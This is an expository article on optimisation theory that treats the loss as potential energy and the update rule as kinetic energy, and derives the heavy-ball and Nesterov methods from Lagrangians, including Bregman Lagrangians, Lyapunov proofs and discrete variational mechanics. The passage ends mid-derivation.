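# Optimisers as discrete-time Lagrangian systems: the loss as potential energy and the update rule as kinetic energy

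## What does it mean to call the loss potential energy and the update rule kinetic energy?

In machine learning, an optimiser is the rule that updates a model's parameters step by step to reduce a measure of the model's error, called the loss. One way to study optimisers is to treat the parameters as the position of a particle and the loss as its potential energy, as in classical mechanics. The update rule determines the particle's inertia and friction, and training is the particle's motion towards lower potential energy. Mechanics derives such motions from a single function, the Lagrangian. A large body of theory applies to any optimiser that has one, including results on conserved quantities and on how to simulate motion faithfully.

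### Three optimisers

The vector x lists the numerical parameters of a model, such as a neural network. The loss f(x) is a number that measures how badly the model does with those parameters. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) describes the usual case, where the model predicts an output for each training example, a function scores each prediction, for example by half its squared distance from the right answer, and the loss is the average score. Training searches for an x that makes f(x) small.

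The search relies on the gradient ∇f(x), the vector of slopes of f along each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

x(k+1) = x(k) − η∇f(x(k)).

Here k counts the steps and η > 0 is the learning rate, also called the step size. The mechanical picture starts from the exact gradient, although most training estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. If η is small, one step lowers the loss by about η|∇f|². As η tends to zero, the steps approach a continuous path, the gradient flow dx/dt = −∇f(x), with time t = ηk.

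The curvature of the loss limits how large η can be. Take a loss with one parameter, f(x) = ½λx², whose curvature is λ. The gradient is λx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is much less than 1, x moves slowly towards the minimum at zero. Between 1 and 2, x jumps past the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it, and above 2 it diverges. A loss with many parameters has many curvatures at once, and the largest, L, limits the learning rate for all of them. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) run gradient descent on a two-parameter quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 0.03 and η = 1.8. Each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8, so the path zigzags, and the shallow one by 0.946, so it shrinks slowly. Gradient descent needs 149 steps to bring the loss below a hundred-millionth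 of its starting value.

Momentum is the standard remedy for this slowness. The heavy-ball method, which comes from Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one:

x(k+1) = x(k) − η∇f(x(k)) + β(x(k) − x(k−1)), with β between 0 and 1.

Each step is thus a weighted sum of all past gradients, with older gradients counting less. Gradients along a shallow direction tend to keep the same sign and add up, while those across a steep valley alternate in sign and largely cancel.

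Nesterov's method of 1983 also reuses the previous step, but it takes the gradient at the point to which that step would carry the parameters:

y(k) = x(k) + β(x(k) − x(k−1)), and then x(k+1) = y(k) − η∇f(y(k)).

In the common version, β equals (k−1)/(k+2). The method became famous for its guarantee on convex losses, whose graphs never dip below any of their tangents. Let R be the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, and let η = 1/L. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015) recall in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one is then at most 2LR²/(k+1)². For gradient descent the bound is 2LR²/(k+4). To guarantee a gap of at most LR²/10,000, gradient descent needs about 20,000 steps and Nesterov's method about 140.

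### A particle, its Lagrangian and its action

A particle of mass m at position x moves with velocity x′ = dx/dt. Its kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is T = ½m|x′|². Its potential energy V(x) is the energy it has because of its position, and the force −∇V pushes it towards lower potential. The analogy sets V equal to the loss f. The particle moves in a space with one dimension for each parameter, which means billions of dimensions for a large network.

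People often describe this as a ball rolling down a landscape whose height is the loss, which is nearly but not exactly the same thing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Heavy sphere, method of the* starts from a point moving under gravity on the surface y = f(x), where the force is the gradient divided by 1 + |∇f|². Near a minimum the gradient is small and the divisor is close to 1, so the usual equation leaves the divisor out. The mathematics of optimisers uses this simpler equation, which describes a particle with f itself as the potential.

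The Lagrangian is the difference of the two energies,

ℒ(x, x′) = T − V = ½m|x′|² − f(x),

and the action S of a path is the integral of ℒ along it from a starting time to an end time. Every conceivable path between two given points has an action. The path that the particle really follows is one for which small changes that keep both ends in place leave S unchanged to first order. To turn this condition into an equation, replace the path x(t) by x(t) + εw(t), where ε is tiny and w is any function that vanishes at both ends. To first order the action changes by

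ε ∫ (∂ℒ/∂x · w + ∂ℒ/∂x′ · w′) dt.

Integration by parts moves the derivative off w′. The boundary terms vanish because w does, and what remains is ε ∫ (∂ℒ/∂x − d/dt ∂ℒ/∂x′) · w dt. This is zero for every w only if

d/dt (∂ℒ/∂x′) = ∂ℒ/∂x,

which is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For the Lagrangian above, ∂ℒ/∂x′ is mx′ and ∂ℒ/∂x is −∇f, so the equation reads mx″ = −∇f(x): mass times acceleration equals force, Newton's law. The minus sign in T − V matters, since T + V would have produced a particle that accelerates uphill. Textbooks often speak of the path of "least" action, but the derivation uses only the first-order condition, and whether an optimiser's path minimises anything is a separate question.

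### Why the particle needs friction

A particle that obeys Newton's law makes a bad optimiser because it never loses energy. Its total energy is E = ½m|x′|² + f(x), which changes at the rate x′ · (mx″ + ∇f), and Newton's law makes this rate zero. In the valley ½λx², a particle that starts at rest from x₀ follows x(t) = x₀ cos(t√(λ/m)). It passes through the minimum at its highest speed, climbs to the same height on the far side, and repeats this for ever. *Hamiltonian Descent Methods* (2018) describes the general case as an endless exchange of energy between position and momentum.

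A friction force proportional to the velocity, −μx′, removes energy:

mx″ + μx′ = −∇f(x).

Now E changes at the rate −μ|x′|², so it falls for as long as the particle moves, and the particle can rest only where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor local minimum. In the valley ½λx², the particle overshoots and oscillates if μ² is less than 4mλ, and otherwise approaches the minimum without oscillating. A single μ therefore cannot suit all curvatures of a loss, because the particle may oscillate along the steep directions and crawl along the shallow ones.

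A particle with constant mass and ordinary kinetic energy needs friction to settle, but some others do not. In *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, De Luca and Silverstein (2022) built an optimiser from a particle whose top speed shrinks with the loss. The particle conserves energy exactly in continuous time, yet it slows almost to a stop as the loss approaches zero.

The Lagrangian T − V cannot produce the friction term, because friction is not the gradient of any potential. One way out is to add the friction by hand, as an extra force in the Euler–Lagrange equation, which is the route of *A physics-inspired nonlinear momentum method for gradient descent* (2025). The equation of motion comes out right, but it no longer follows from the action alone. The other way keeps the action principle and lets the Lagrangian depend on time. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, whose subject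 is the training of neural networks, use

ℒ(x, x′, t) = exp(μt/m) (½m|x′|² − f(x)).

The same two derivatives give the equation of motion. The first, ∂ℒ/∂x′, is exp(μt/m) mx′. Its time derivative has two parts, because both the exponential and the velocity change:

d/dt (∂ℒ/∂x′) = exp(μt/m) (mx″ + μx′).

The second, ∂ℒ/∂x, is −exp(μt/m) ∇f(x). Setting the two sides equal and dividing by the exponential, which is never zero, gives mx″ + μx′ = −∇f(x), the equation of motion for a particle with friction.

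The growing factor exp(μt/m) in front of the Lagrangian slows the particle down because it makes the momentum exp(μt/m) mx′, the momentum of a particle whose mass increases with time. Where the loss is flat, no force acts and the momentum stays constant, so the velocity must shrink as exp(−μt/m). This damping depends on the Lagrangian's explicit time-dependence. *On Symplectic Optimization* (2018) makes the same point about a wider family of Lagrangians, for which the motion converges rapidly with explicit time-dependence but oscillates around the minimum without it.

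### The dictionary

To get from the moving particle back to an optimiser, cut time into ticks of length h and let x(k) be the position at tick k. Holanda and Cunha (2026), in *Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training*, replace the acceleration by (x(k+1) − 2x(k) + x(k−1))/h² and the velocity by (x(k) − x(k−1))/h. Putting these into the equation with friction and solving for x(k+1) gives

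x(k+1) = x(k) + (1 − hμ/m)(x(k) − x(k−1)) − (h²/m)∇f(x(k)).

This is the heavy-ball method, with η = h²/m and β = 1 − hμ/m.

| Mechanics | Optimiser |
|---|---|
| position x | parameters |
| potential energy f(x) | loss |
| force −∇f(x) | minus the gradient |
| speed | length of the last step, divided by h |
| mass m | h²/η |
| friction μ | (1 − β)m/h |
| form of the kinetic energy | the optimiser's measure of distance |

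For example, the common setting β = 0.9 with η = 0.01 corresponds to a particle with mass m = 1, friction μ = 1 and time step h = 0.1. Other particles correspond to the same setting, because η and β don't fix all three of m, μ and h, which leaves the unit of time free. The choice of finite differences also changes the mass slightly, which matters for plain gradient descent, where β is zero and the inertia is hard to see.

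The momentum coefficient β is the fraction of its speed that the particle keeps at each step when no force acts. With β = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the speed is left after ten steps. On a constant slope, the particle reaches a terminal velocity −∇f/μ, at which friction balances the force. The optimiser's step size then settles at η|∇f|/(1 − β), which is ten times the gradient-descent step for β = 0.9. This larger step explains much of momentum's effect on long shallow stretches of the loss.

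Nesterov's method fits the same dictionary, but its friction varies. Its momentum coefficient (k−1)/(k+2) equals 1 − 3/(k+2), so for mass 1 and tick h = √η, the friction (1 − β)m/h is roughly 3/(kh), or 3/t. Su and colleagues derived x″ + (3/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 as the exact limit of the method for small steps. The friction is heavy at first, so the particle approaches smoothly, but it later becomes so light that the particle overshoots. On the two-parameter valley from before, with a smaller learning rate than gradient descent had, Gasnikov and colleagues saw Nesterov's method first reach the hundred-millionth level after 107 steps, then swing back out and stay below that level only from step 381. Holanda and Cunha note that, to first order in h, using the gradient at the look-ahead point adds a smaller friction proportional to the curvature, so the particle loses more speed in steep directions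 than in shallow ones.

The last row of the table needs more explanation. Tanaka and Kunin point out that a gradient-descent step is the solution of a small minimisation problem: x(k+1) is the point z that makes

∇f(x(k)) · z + |z − x(k)|²/(2η)

as small as possible. The first term favours points downhill, and the second is a cost for moving far. Put η = h²/m into the second term and it becomes ½m|(z − x(k))/h|², which is the kinetic energy of a particle that covers the step in one tick. An optimiser that measures distance differently has a different kinetic energy. Suppose that moving parameter i costs mᵢ times as much as before. The optimiser then divides the learning rate for that parameter by mᵢ, and the corresponding kinetic energy is ½ Σ mᵢ(xᵢ′)², that of a particle heavier in some directions than in others. More general measures of distance, the Bregman divergences, lead to the Bregman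 Lagrangian, from which a whole family of accelerated methods follows.

Tanaka and Kunin sum up the analogy by matching the learning rule with the kinetic energy and the loss with the potential energy. This is shorthand, because the update rule also determines the friction and the time-dependence of the Lagrangian. For example, two heavy-ball runs with η = 0.01, one with β = 0.9 and the other with β = 0.99, both have the kinetic energy ½|x′|² when the mass is 1 and the tick is 0.1. They are different optimisers because the friction is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. In the Lagrangian, this difference appears in the exponential factor, exp(t) or exp(0.1t), which multiplies both the kinetic energy and the loss. The update rule can also add a term to the potential energy. Weight decay, a common part of the update that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, appears in Tanaka and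 Kunin's Lagrangian as a term proportional to |x|² added to the loss.

### Where the idea comes from

Momentum methods have been linked to differential equations from the start. In a paper received by its journal in November 1962, Polyak studied methods that compute each new point from several earlier ones, along with continuous versions in which a trajectory obeys a higher-order differential equation. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, Nesterov's 1983 method grew out of the analysis of the heavy ball, Polyak's momentum method. Three decades later, Su and colleagues derived an equation of motion for Nesterov's method by letting its steps shrink toward zero. Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan (2016), in *A Variational Perspective on Accelerated Methods in Optimization*, instead started with a Lagrangian, derived its equation of motion, and then looked for discrete algorithms that follow it and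 converge at the same rate. In 2021, Tanaka and Kunin applied that Lagrangian to neural networks trained with a small but nonzero learning rate, and studied what happens when the loss has a symmetry that the kinetic energy lacks.

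## How does one Lagrangian generate the accelerated methods?

The Lagrangian of a particle with constant friction carries the factor exp(μt/m). In Nesterov's method the friction fades as 3/t, and the factor becomes t³. With mass 1, the Lagrangian is

ℒ(x, x′, t) = t³(½|x′|² − f(x)).

Here ∂ℒ/∂x′ is t³x′, which changes at the rate t³x″ + 3t²x′, and ∂ℒ/∂x is −t³∇f(x). The Euler–Lagrange equation sets the two equal, and dividing by t³ gives Nesterov's differential equation:

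x″ + (3/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0.

For any growing factor w(t), the same calculation gives the friction w′/w, so a factor that grows as a power of time gives friction that keeps weakening but never reaches zero. Wibisono and colleagues treated the t³ Lagrangian as one member of a large family, each of which yields a motion that reduces a convex loss at a guaranteed rate.

### The clock of Nesterov's method

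To connect the differential equation with the algorithm, write the two lines of Nesterov's method as one:

x(k+1) − x(k) = (1 − 3/(k+2))(x(k) − x(k−1)) − η∇f(y(k)).

Su and colleagues suppose that step k happens at time t = k√η and that the iterates lie close to a smooth path x(t). Divide the line by √η. By Taylor expansion, the new step becomes x′ + ½√η x″ and the previous one x′ − ½√η x″. The momentum coefficient is close to 1 − 3√η/t, because k = t/√η. Up to smaller terms,

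x′ + ½√η x″ = (1 − 3√η/t)(x′ − ½√η x″) − √η∇f(x).

The x′ on each side cancels, and the terms proportional to √η give x″ + (3/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0. Su and colleagues also proved that, over any fixed time interval, the largest distance between the iterates and the path tends to zero as η tends to zero. The proof does not cover an unlimited number of steps at a fixed learning rate.

Much of the method's speed comes from covering more time per step. On gradient flow's time scale, t = ηk, a thousand steps at η = 0.01 cover 10 units of time. Nesterov's method covers 100 units in the same number of steps. On a convex loss, the gap to the lowest loss is at most R²/(2t) for gradient flow and 2R²/t² for Nesterov's equation, where R is the distance from the start to a minimiser. After the thousand steps, these bounds are 0.05R² and 0.0002R².

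The particle starts at rest, and its friction coefficient is infinite at t = 0, so its initial acceleration is −∇f/4, a quarter of what it would be without friction. This fits the slow start that users of the method observe.

### The Bregman Lagrangian

Some accelerated methods use a non-Euclidean distance, so their Lagrangian needs a different kinetic energy. Wibisono and colleagues tried replacing |x′|² with a squared length that varies from place to place, as given by the second derivatives of a convex function φ. The resulting equation of motion contains third derivatives of φ, and they could not obtain a convergence rate from it. Using a Bregman divergence instead eliminates the third derivatives and yields a convergence rate.

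The Bregman divergence of a differentiable convex function φ is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at x:

D_φ(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − ∇φ(x) · (y − x).

The Bregman divergence is never negative, because φ is convex. For φ(x) = ½|x|² it equals ½|y − x|², half the squared distance. For lists of probabilities, φ(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ/xᵢ). This divergence is not symmetric. It is 0.51 for y = (0.5, 0.5) and x = (0.9, 0.1), and 0.37 when x and y are swapped.

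The Bregman Lagrangian is

ℒ(x, x′, t) = exp(α_t + γ_t) [D_φ(x + exp(−α_t)x′, x) − exp(β_t)f(x)].

The divergence between the look-ahead point z = x + exp(−α_t)x′ and the present position x plays the role of kinetic energy, and the weighted loss plays the role of potential energy. The particle would reach z if it kept its present velocity for a time exp(−α_t). The function β_t is unrelated to the momentum coefficient β.

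| Function | What it sets | Value for Nesterov's equation |
|---|---|---|
| α_t | how far ahead z lies: a time exp(−α_t) | log(2/t) |
| β_t | the weight of the loss against the kinetic energy | 2 log(t/2) |
| γ_t | the growth of the overall factor, and so the damping | 2 log t |

With the ordinary distance, the Lagrangian becomes exp(γ_t − α_t)(½|x′|² − exp(2α_t + β_t)f(x)). Substituting the values from the table gives ½t³(½|x′|² − f(x)), which is Nesterov's Lagrangian times a constant that drops out of the equation of motion.

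Wibisono and colleagues impose two relations on the three functions, which they call ideal scaling:

dγ_t/dt = exp(α_t) and dβ_t/dt ≤ exp(α_t).

The equality simplifies the equation of motion. The two derivatives of the Lagrangian are

∂ℒ/∂x′ = exp(γ_t)[∇φ(z) − ∇φ(x)],

∂ℒ/∂x = exp(α_t + γ_t)[∇φ(z) − ∇φ(x) − exp(−α_t)∇²φ(x)x′ − exp(β_t)∇f(x)].

The time derivative of the first line is

exp(γ_t)[(dγ_t/dt)(∇φ(z) − ∇φ(x)) + d/dt ∇φ(z) − ∇²φ(x)x′].

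Set this equal to the second line. The term with the second derivatives, ∇²φ(x)x′, stands on both sides and cancels. Because dγ_t/dt equals exp(α_t), the difference ∇φ(z) − ∇φ(x) cancels too, which leaves

d/dt ∇φ(z) = −exp(α_t + β_t)∇f(x).

For Nesterov's equation this becomes z′ = −(t/2)∇f(x), and the definition of z gives x′ = (2/t)(z − x). The look-ahead point z moves along the negative gradient with a weight t/2 that grows over time, while the particle x moves toward z with a weight 2/t that shrinks. Neither equation has a separate friction term because the lag of x behind z accounts for the friction.

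According to *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (2021), the accelerated paths minimise the action only locally.

### Proof of the convergence rate

The steady fall of mechanical energy is not enough to prove a rate. It shows only that the loss never exceeds its starting value when the particle starts at rest, and the loss can still rise for a while along the way. The proof therefore needs another quantity that can only fall along the path, known as a Lyapunov function. Wibisono and colleagues use

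E(t) = D_φ(x*, z) + exp(β_t)(f(x) − f(x*)),

where x* is the minimiser. The first term measures how far the look-ahead point is from the minimiser, and the second is the gap in the loss with a growing weight.

Start with the rate of change of the first term. Differentiating the definition of the divergence, the terms with z′ cancel and −(d/dt ∇φ(z)) · (x* − z) remains. By the equation of motion, this equals exp(α_t + β_t)∇f(x) · (x* − z). Since z = x + exp(−α_t)x′, it splits into two parts:

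exp(α_t + β_t)∇f(x) · (x* − x) − exp(β_t)∇f(x) · x′.

The second term of E changes at the rate

(dβ_t/dt) exp(β_t)(f(x) − f(x*)) + exp(β_t)∇f(x) · x′.

In the sum, the two terms with ∇f(x) · x′ cancel. These are the terms that make the loss itself go up and down as the particle moves, and without them

dE/dt = exp(α_t + β_t)∇f(x) · (x* − x) + (dβ_t/dt) exp(β_t)(f(x) − f(x*)).

Now convexity enters. The tangent at x lies below the loss at x*, so ∇f(x) · (x* − x) ≤ −(f(x) − f(x*)). This gives

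dE/dt ≤ (dβ_t/dt − exp(α_t)) exp(β_t)(f(x) − f(x*)) ≤ 0,

where the last step uses the inequality in the ideal scaling. So E never exceeds its starting value E₀. Because the divergence in E is never negative, exp(β_t)(f(x) − f(x*)) is at most E₀ as well, and therefore

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ E₀ exp(−β_t).

For Nesterov's equation, E₀ is ½R² and exp(β_t) is t²/4, which gives the bound 2R²/t². Substituting t = k√η and η = 1/L gives 2LR²/k², which is almost the same as the bound 2LR²/(k+1)² for the algorithm itself.

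Su and colleagues showed that the constant 2 in this worst-case bound cannot be smaller. Their example is a loss of constant slope, on which the particle follows the path x₀ − t²/8, with the slope levelling off at the minimum. The more abruptly it levels off, the closer the gap comes to the bound at the moment when the loss has fallen by half, and it can come arbitrarily close. On a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, the gap shrinks faster, as 1/t³.

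The proof also explains the 3 in the friction coefficient 3/t. Su and colleagues had found that the equation x″ + (r/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 guarantees a 1/t² rate for convex losses only if r is at least 3. In the Bregman family, this equation has α_t = log((r−1)/t), γ_t = (r−1) log t and β_t = 2 log(t/(r−1)). The condition dβ_t/dt ≤ exp(α_t) becomes 2/t ≤ (r−1)/t, which means r ≥ 3. A larger r keeps the rate but worsens the constant. The bound is (r−1)²R²/(2t²), which is 2R²/t² for r = 3 and 8R²/t² for r = 5.

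### What convexity does in the proof

The derivation of the equation of motion does not assume that the loss is convex. The proof of the convergence rate uses convexity once, in the inequality that the loss at x* is at least the value there of the tangent at x. Neural network losses do not satisfy this inequality in general. For example, the smallest two-layer network outputs the product ab of its two weights, and training it to output 1 gives the loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)². This loss has its minimum value of 0 at (1, 1). At the origin the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero, so the tangent there equals ½ everywhere and the inequality fails.

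A particle at rest at the origin stays there. Its distance to the nearest minimiser is √2, so the bound would be 4/t², which would require a loss below ½ from about t = 2.8 onwards. The bound also fails for a particle that starts at rest anywhere on the line a = −b, because the gradient there points along the line, so the particle never leaves it, and the loss on the line is never below ½.

The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the particle reaches the lowest loss of a neural network, or that Nesterov's method trains the network faster than gradient descent. The equation of motion still holds for such a loss, and friction still reduces the particle's mechanical energy. Proving a convergence rate for neural networks requires a different argument.

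### One path at many speeds

The bound exp(−β_t) seems to allow any rate at all, since β_t can grow as fast as one likes if α_t grows with it. The reason is that time in the model is arbitrary. Let x(t) be a solution and let τ(t) be an increasing function. The path y(t) = x(τ(t)) runs through the same points at different times. Changing the variable in the action integral shows that y makes the action of a new Lagrangian stationary,

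τ′(t) ℒ(y, y′/τ′(t), τ(t)).

Wibisono and colleagues proved that this is again a Bregman Lagrangian. In terms of the old α, β and γ, its parameters are α(τ(t)) + log τ′(t), β(τ(t)) and γ(τ(t)). The new path has the same look-ahead points as the old one, because its velocity is multiplied by τ′ and its look-ahead time is divided by τ′. If the old parameters satisfy ideal scaling, the new ones do too.

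For example, run Nesterov's path with τ(t) = t². The chain rule turns its equation into

y″ + (5/t)y′ + 4t²∇f(y) = 0.

This particle reaches at time 10 the point that Nesterov's particle reaches at time 100, so its bound is 2R²/t⁴. More generally, τ(t) = t^(p/2) yields, for every p > 0,

x″ + ((p+1)/t)x′ + Cp²t^(p−2)∇f(x) = 0,

where C is a positive constant, equal to ¼ when Nesterov's equation is the starting point. The rate is 1/t^p. Exponential rates are available in the same way: x″ + cx′ + c²exp(ct)∇f(x) = 0 has the rate exp(−ct).

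Gradient flow can also match the convergence rate of Nesterov's equation if we rescale time. Under x′ = −t∇f(x), which is gradient flow with time rescaled, the gap between the loss and its minimum also shrinks as 1/t². We therefore can't tell which of two methods is better from the convergence rates of their differential equations alone.

### Why a faster clock does not make a faster algorithm

An algorithm's work is measured by the number of gradients it computes, however much time each step covers in the model. Running gradient flow r times faster on the loss ½λx² gives x′ = −rλx, and gradient descent is then stable only for steps of length at most 2/(rλ). With curvatures up to L, k steps can therefore cover a time of at most 2k/(rL). The factor r cancels out of the final loss, so the algorithm gains nothing from the faster flow. This is the simplest example in Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo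 (2025), *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*.

The same three researchers had earlier analysed the accelerated family in *Essential convergence rate of ordinary differential equations appearing in optimization* (2022). On the loss ½λx², the equation with exponent p describes a spring whose stiffness grows as t^(p−2). At late times the particle oscillates with a frequency proportional to t^(p/2−1). An explicit method, which computes the next point directly from gradients it already has, is stable only if the step length times this frequency stays below some constant, so the steps must shrink as t^(1−p/2).

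For p = 4 this means steps proportional to 1/t, which add up to a time of only about √k after k steps, so the rate 1/t⁴ becomes 1/k². For general p, the sum of the steps makes t^(p/2) proportional to k, so 1/t^p always becomes 1/k². The exponential equation also ends up with a 1/k² rate, because its steps must shrink as exp(−ct/2), which makes exp(ct/2) proportional to k and exp(−ct) proportional to 1/k².

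Ushiyama and colleagues generalise this by choosing, for each path, a reference clock on which the largest frequency or decay rate of the linearised motion stays roughly constant. For the accelerated family, this is the p = 2 clock, the clock of Nesterov's method. They prove that k stable steps of a fixed explicit method cover an amount of reference time at most proportional to k, whatever clock the equation uses. The 2025 paper extends the definition to the worst case over many losses and starting points.

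The argument relies on linear stability, so it is weaker for losses that are far from quadratic. On f(x) = x⁴/4, Ushiyama and colleagues found numerically that steps could grow much faster than the linear analysis allows. They also do not settle what a method could achieve if its region of stability expanded during the run.

Nesterov proved the 1/k² limit for gradient methods independently of this argument, using a family of hard convex losses in which each parameter interacts only with its neighbours in a long chain. A method that starts from zero and moves only along gradients it has seen can make at most one more parameter nonzero with each gradient. After k gradients, the rest of the chain is still at zero, and the remaining error is of order LR²/k². The proof requires a chain of more than about 2k parameters, so the limit does not apply to arbitrarily long runs on problems with few parameters.

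Algorithms that use higher derivatives of the loss can reach faster polynomial rates. Wibisono and colleagues connect the equation with exponent p to a method that, at each step, minimises a Taylor approximation of degree p − 1 to the loss, plus a penalty on distance. This method has the rate 1/k^p if the derivatives of order p − 1 do not change too abruptly. For p = 3 it is an accelerated form of Newton's method and needs the matrix of second derivatives, which has a million entries for a model with a thousand parameters. Wibisono and Wilson (2015) note in *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* that a faster rate requires heavier computation and stricter assumptions on the smoothness of the loss. Turning the flows into stable algorithms also takes care, because even for p = 2 the most obvious way of dividing them into steps diverges.

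### Strongly convex losses

Plain gradients can give an exponential rate if the loss is strongly convex. A loss is strongly convex with constant σ > 0 if it lies above each of its tangents by at least ½σ times the squared distance from the point of contact, so its curvature is at least σ in every direction.

The first Bregman Lagrangian is a poor fit here. It reaches an exponential rate only by multiplying the force by exp(ct), which forces the steps to shrink. Wilson, Recht and Jordan (2018), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization*, therefore introduced a second one:

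ℒ(x, x′, t) = exp(α_t + β_t + γ_t)[σD_φ(x + exp(−α_t)x′, x) − f(x)].

The weight exp(β_t) now multiplies the kinetic energy as well as the loss, so the loss no longer gains weight relative to the kinetic energy. With the ordinary distance, take exp(α_t) = √σ and β_t = γ_t = √σ t. The Lagrangian becomes, up to a constant factor, exp(2√σ t)(½|x′|² − f(x)), and the equation of motion is

x″ + 2√σ x′ + ∇f(x) = 0.

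This is again the particle with constant friction, with mass 1 and μ = 2√σ, where σ is the strong convexity constant. This friction is just enough to prevent oscillation in the slowest direction, which has the smallest allowed curvature, λ = σ. The particle oscillates in all steeper directions.

The Lyapunov function is

E(t) = exp(√σ t)[½σ|z − x*|² + f(x) − f(x*)], with z = x + x′/√σ.

The rate of change of E contains one term that could make E grow, proportional to ½σ|x − x*|². The extra gap that strong convexity guarantees between the loss and its tangent cancels this term exactly. So E never increases, and the difference between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−√σ t).

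With Nesterov's time scaling t = k√η and η = 1/L, the exponent is k√(σ/L). If L is 10,000 times σ, the bound falls by a factor of e every 100 steps. Gradient flow has the rate exp(−2σt) with t = ηk, so it takes 5,000 steps to achieve the same reduction. Wilson and colleagues obtain Nesterov's method for strongly convex losses by discretising the accelerated equation, so the faster rate carries over to a discrete algorithm.

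However, the equation does not uniquely determine that algorithm. Wilson and colleagues point out that the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method have the same continuous limit on strongly convex losses. Yet Lessard and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example on which the heavy-ball method fails to converge. The two methods differ only in higher-order terms in the step size, which a Lagrangian for the limiting path cannot contain.

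### Constrained problems

Many optimisation problems come with constraints, for instance that several machines training parts of a model must agree on shared parameters. In September 2026, Chang and Mesbahi (2026), in *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods*, extended the Bregman Lagrangian to convex losses with linear constraints Ax = c. Such problems have a second unknown, a vector ν with one multiplier per constraint, which acts as a price on violating it. The function to work with is

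P(x, ν) = f(x) + ν · (Ax − c) + ½ρ|Ax − c|²,

where ρ > 0 sets an additional penalty. Its standard name is the augmented Lagrangian, although it has no velocities in it and is not a Lagrangian in the sense of mechanics. A solution (x*, ν*) minimises P over x and maximises it over ν.

Chang and Mesbahi give each unknown its own particle and its own Bregman Lagrangian. The parameters x move downhill on P and the multipliers ν move uphill. The two motions are coupled through their look-ahead points: the force on x uses the look-ahead value of ν, and the force on ν uses the look-ahead value of x. With the ordinary distance,

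x″ + (exp(α_t) − dα_t/dt)x′ + exp(2α_t + β_t)∇ₓP(x, z_ν) = 0,

ν″ + (exp(α_t) − dα_t/dt)ν′ − exp(2α_t + β_t)(Az_x − c) = 0,

where z_x and z_ν are the two look-ahead points. The construction also allows an extra friction force on each particle, which comes from a separate dissipation function because the Lagrangians do not contain it.

The Lyapunov function adds the distances of both look-ahead points from the solution to exp(β_t) times the duality gap, G = P(x, ν*) − f(x*). The proof works because both equations use look-ahead points. When one differentiates the function, the terms coupling the two particles add up to (z_ν − ν*) · (Ax* − c), which is zero because the solution satisfies the constraint. The rest follows the unconstrained proof and gives a duality gap of order exp(−β_t).

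The gap is at least ½ρ|Ax − c|², so this bounds the squared violation of the constraint, and the violation itself is guaranteed to shrink only as exp(−β_t/2). Chang and Mesbahi improve this to the full rate exp(−β_t), for both the violation and the error in the loss, if the multiplier's look-ahead point z_ν stays bounded. They show that z_ν stays bounded when the functions that define its distances are strongly convex. For example, when dβ_t/dt equals exp(α_t), the distance is Euclidean and there is no extra friction, exp(β_t)(Ax − c) differs from z_ν only by a constant, so a bounded z_ν makes the violation shrink at the full rate.

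Several earlier flows, including an accelerated version of the alternating direction method of multipliers, are special cases. Chang and Mesbahi report that one earlier flow already had the full rate for the gap, the violation and the loss, so their main addition is a common derivation from Lagrangians. They call the rates exponential, but their simulations use β_t = 2 log(1+t), which guarantees a rate of 1/(1+t)². All the guarantees are for continuous time, where rescaling time can produce any rate, and the paper doesn't bound the number of gradient steps.

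## Can the discrete steps themselves be derived from an action?

A Lagrangian for a smooth path does not determine how to divide the path into steps. Another approach avoids this choice by defining the action on the sequence of iterates itself. The heavy-ball method then follows exactly from an action at any learning rate, if β is greater than zero. Nesterov's method follows from the same action with an added force. Plain gradient descent has no action of this kind.

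### The action of a sequence

The standard reference is Marsden and West (2001), *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*, which reviews algorithms that simulate mechanical systems using a discrete action principle. *Variational Integrators* (West, 2004) traces the theory to work on optimal control in the 1960s.

An ordinary Lagrangian depends on a position and a velocity. A discrete Lagrangian ℒ_k depends on two successive points, x(k) and x(k+1), which between them fix both. Its value stands for the action that the particle accumulates on the way from one to the other. The discrete action of a sequence x(0), …, x(N) is the sum

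S = ℒ_0(x(0), x(1)) + ℒ_1(x(1), x(2)) + … + ℒ_{N−1}(x(N−1), x(N)).

Hold the two end points fixed and move one point x(k) in between. Only two terms of the sum contain x(k), the one for the step that arrives there and the one for the step that leaves. The action is stationary if their derivatives cancel:

D₂ℒ_{k−1}(x(k−1), x(k)) + D₁ℒ_k(x(k), x(k+1)) = 0.

D₁ and D₂ are the gradients with respect to the first and second points. This is the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation, and it holds for every k from 1 to N−1.

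D₂ℒ_{k−1} is the particle's momentum at the end of one step, and −D₁ℒ_k is its momentum at the start of the next. The equation makes the two equal, so the momentum does not jump where two steps meet.

For a particle without friction, the simplest discrete Lagrangian multiplies the length h of a tick by the ordinary Lagrangian, with (x(k+1) − x(k))/h as the velocity:

ℒ_k = h(½m|x(k+1) − x(k)|²/h² − f(x(k))).

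The two derivatives are

D₂ℒ_{k−1} = m(x(k) − x(k−1))/h,

D₁ℒ_k = −m(x(k+1) − x(k))/h − h∇f(x(k)).

Setting their sum to zero and dividing by h gives

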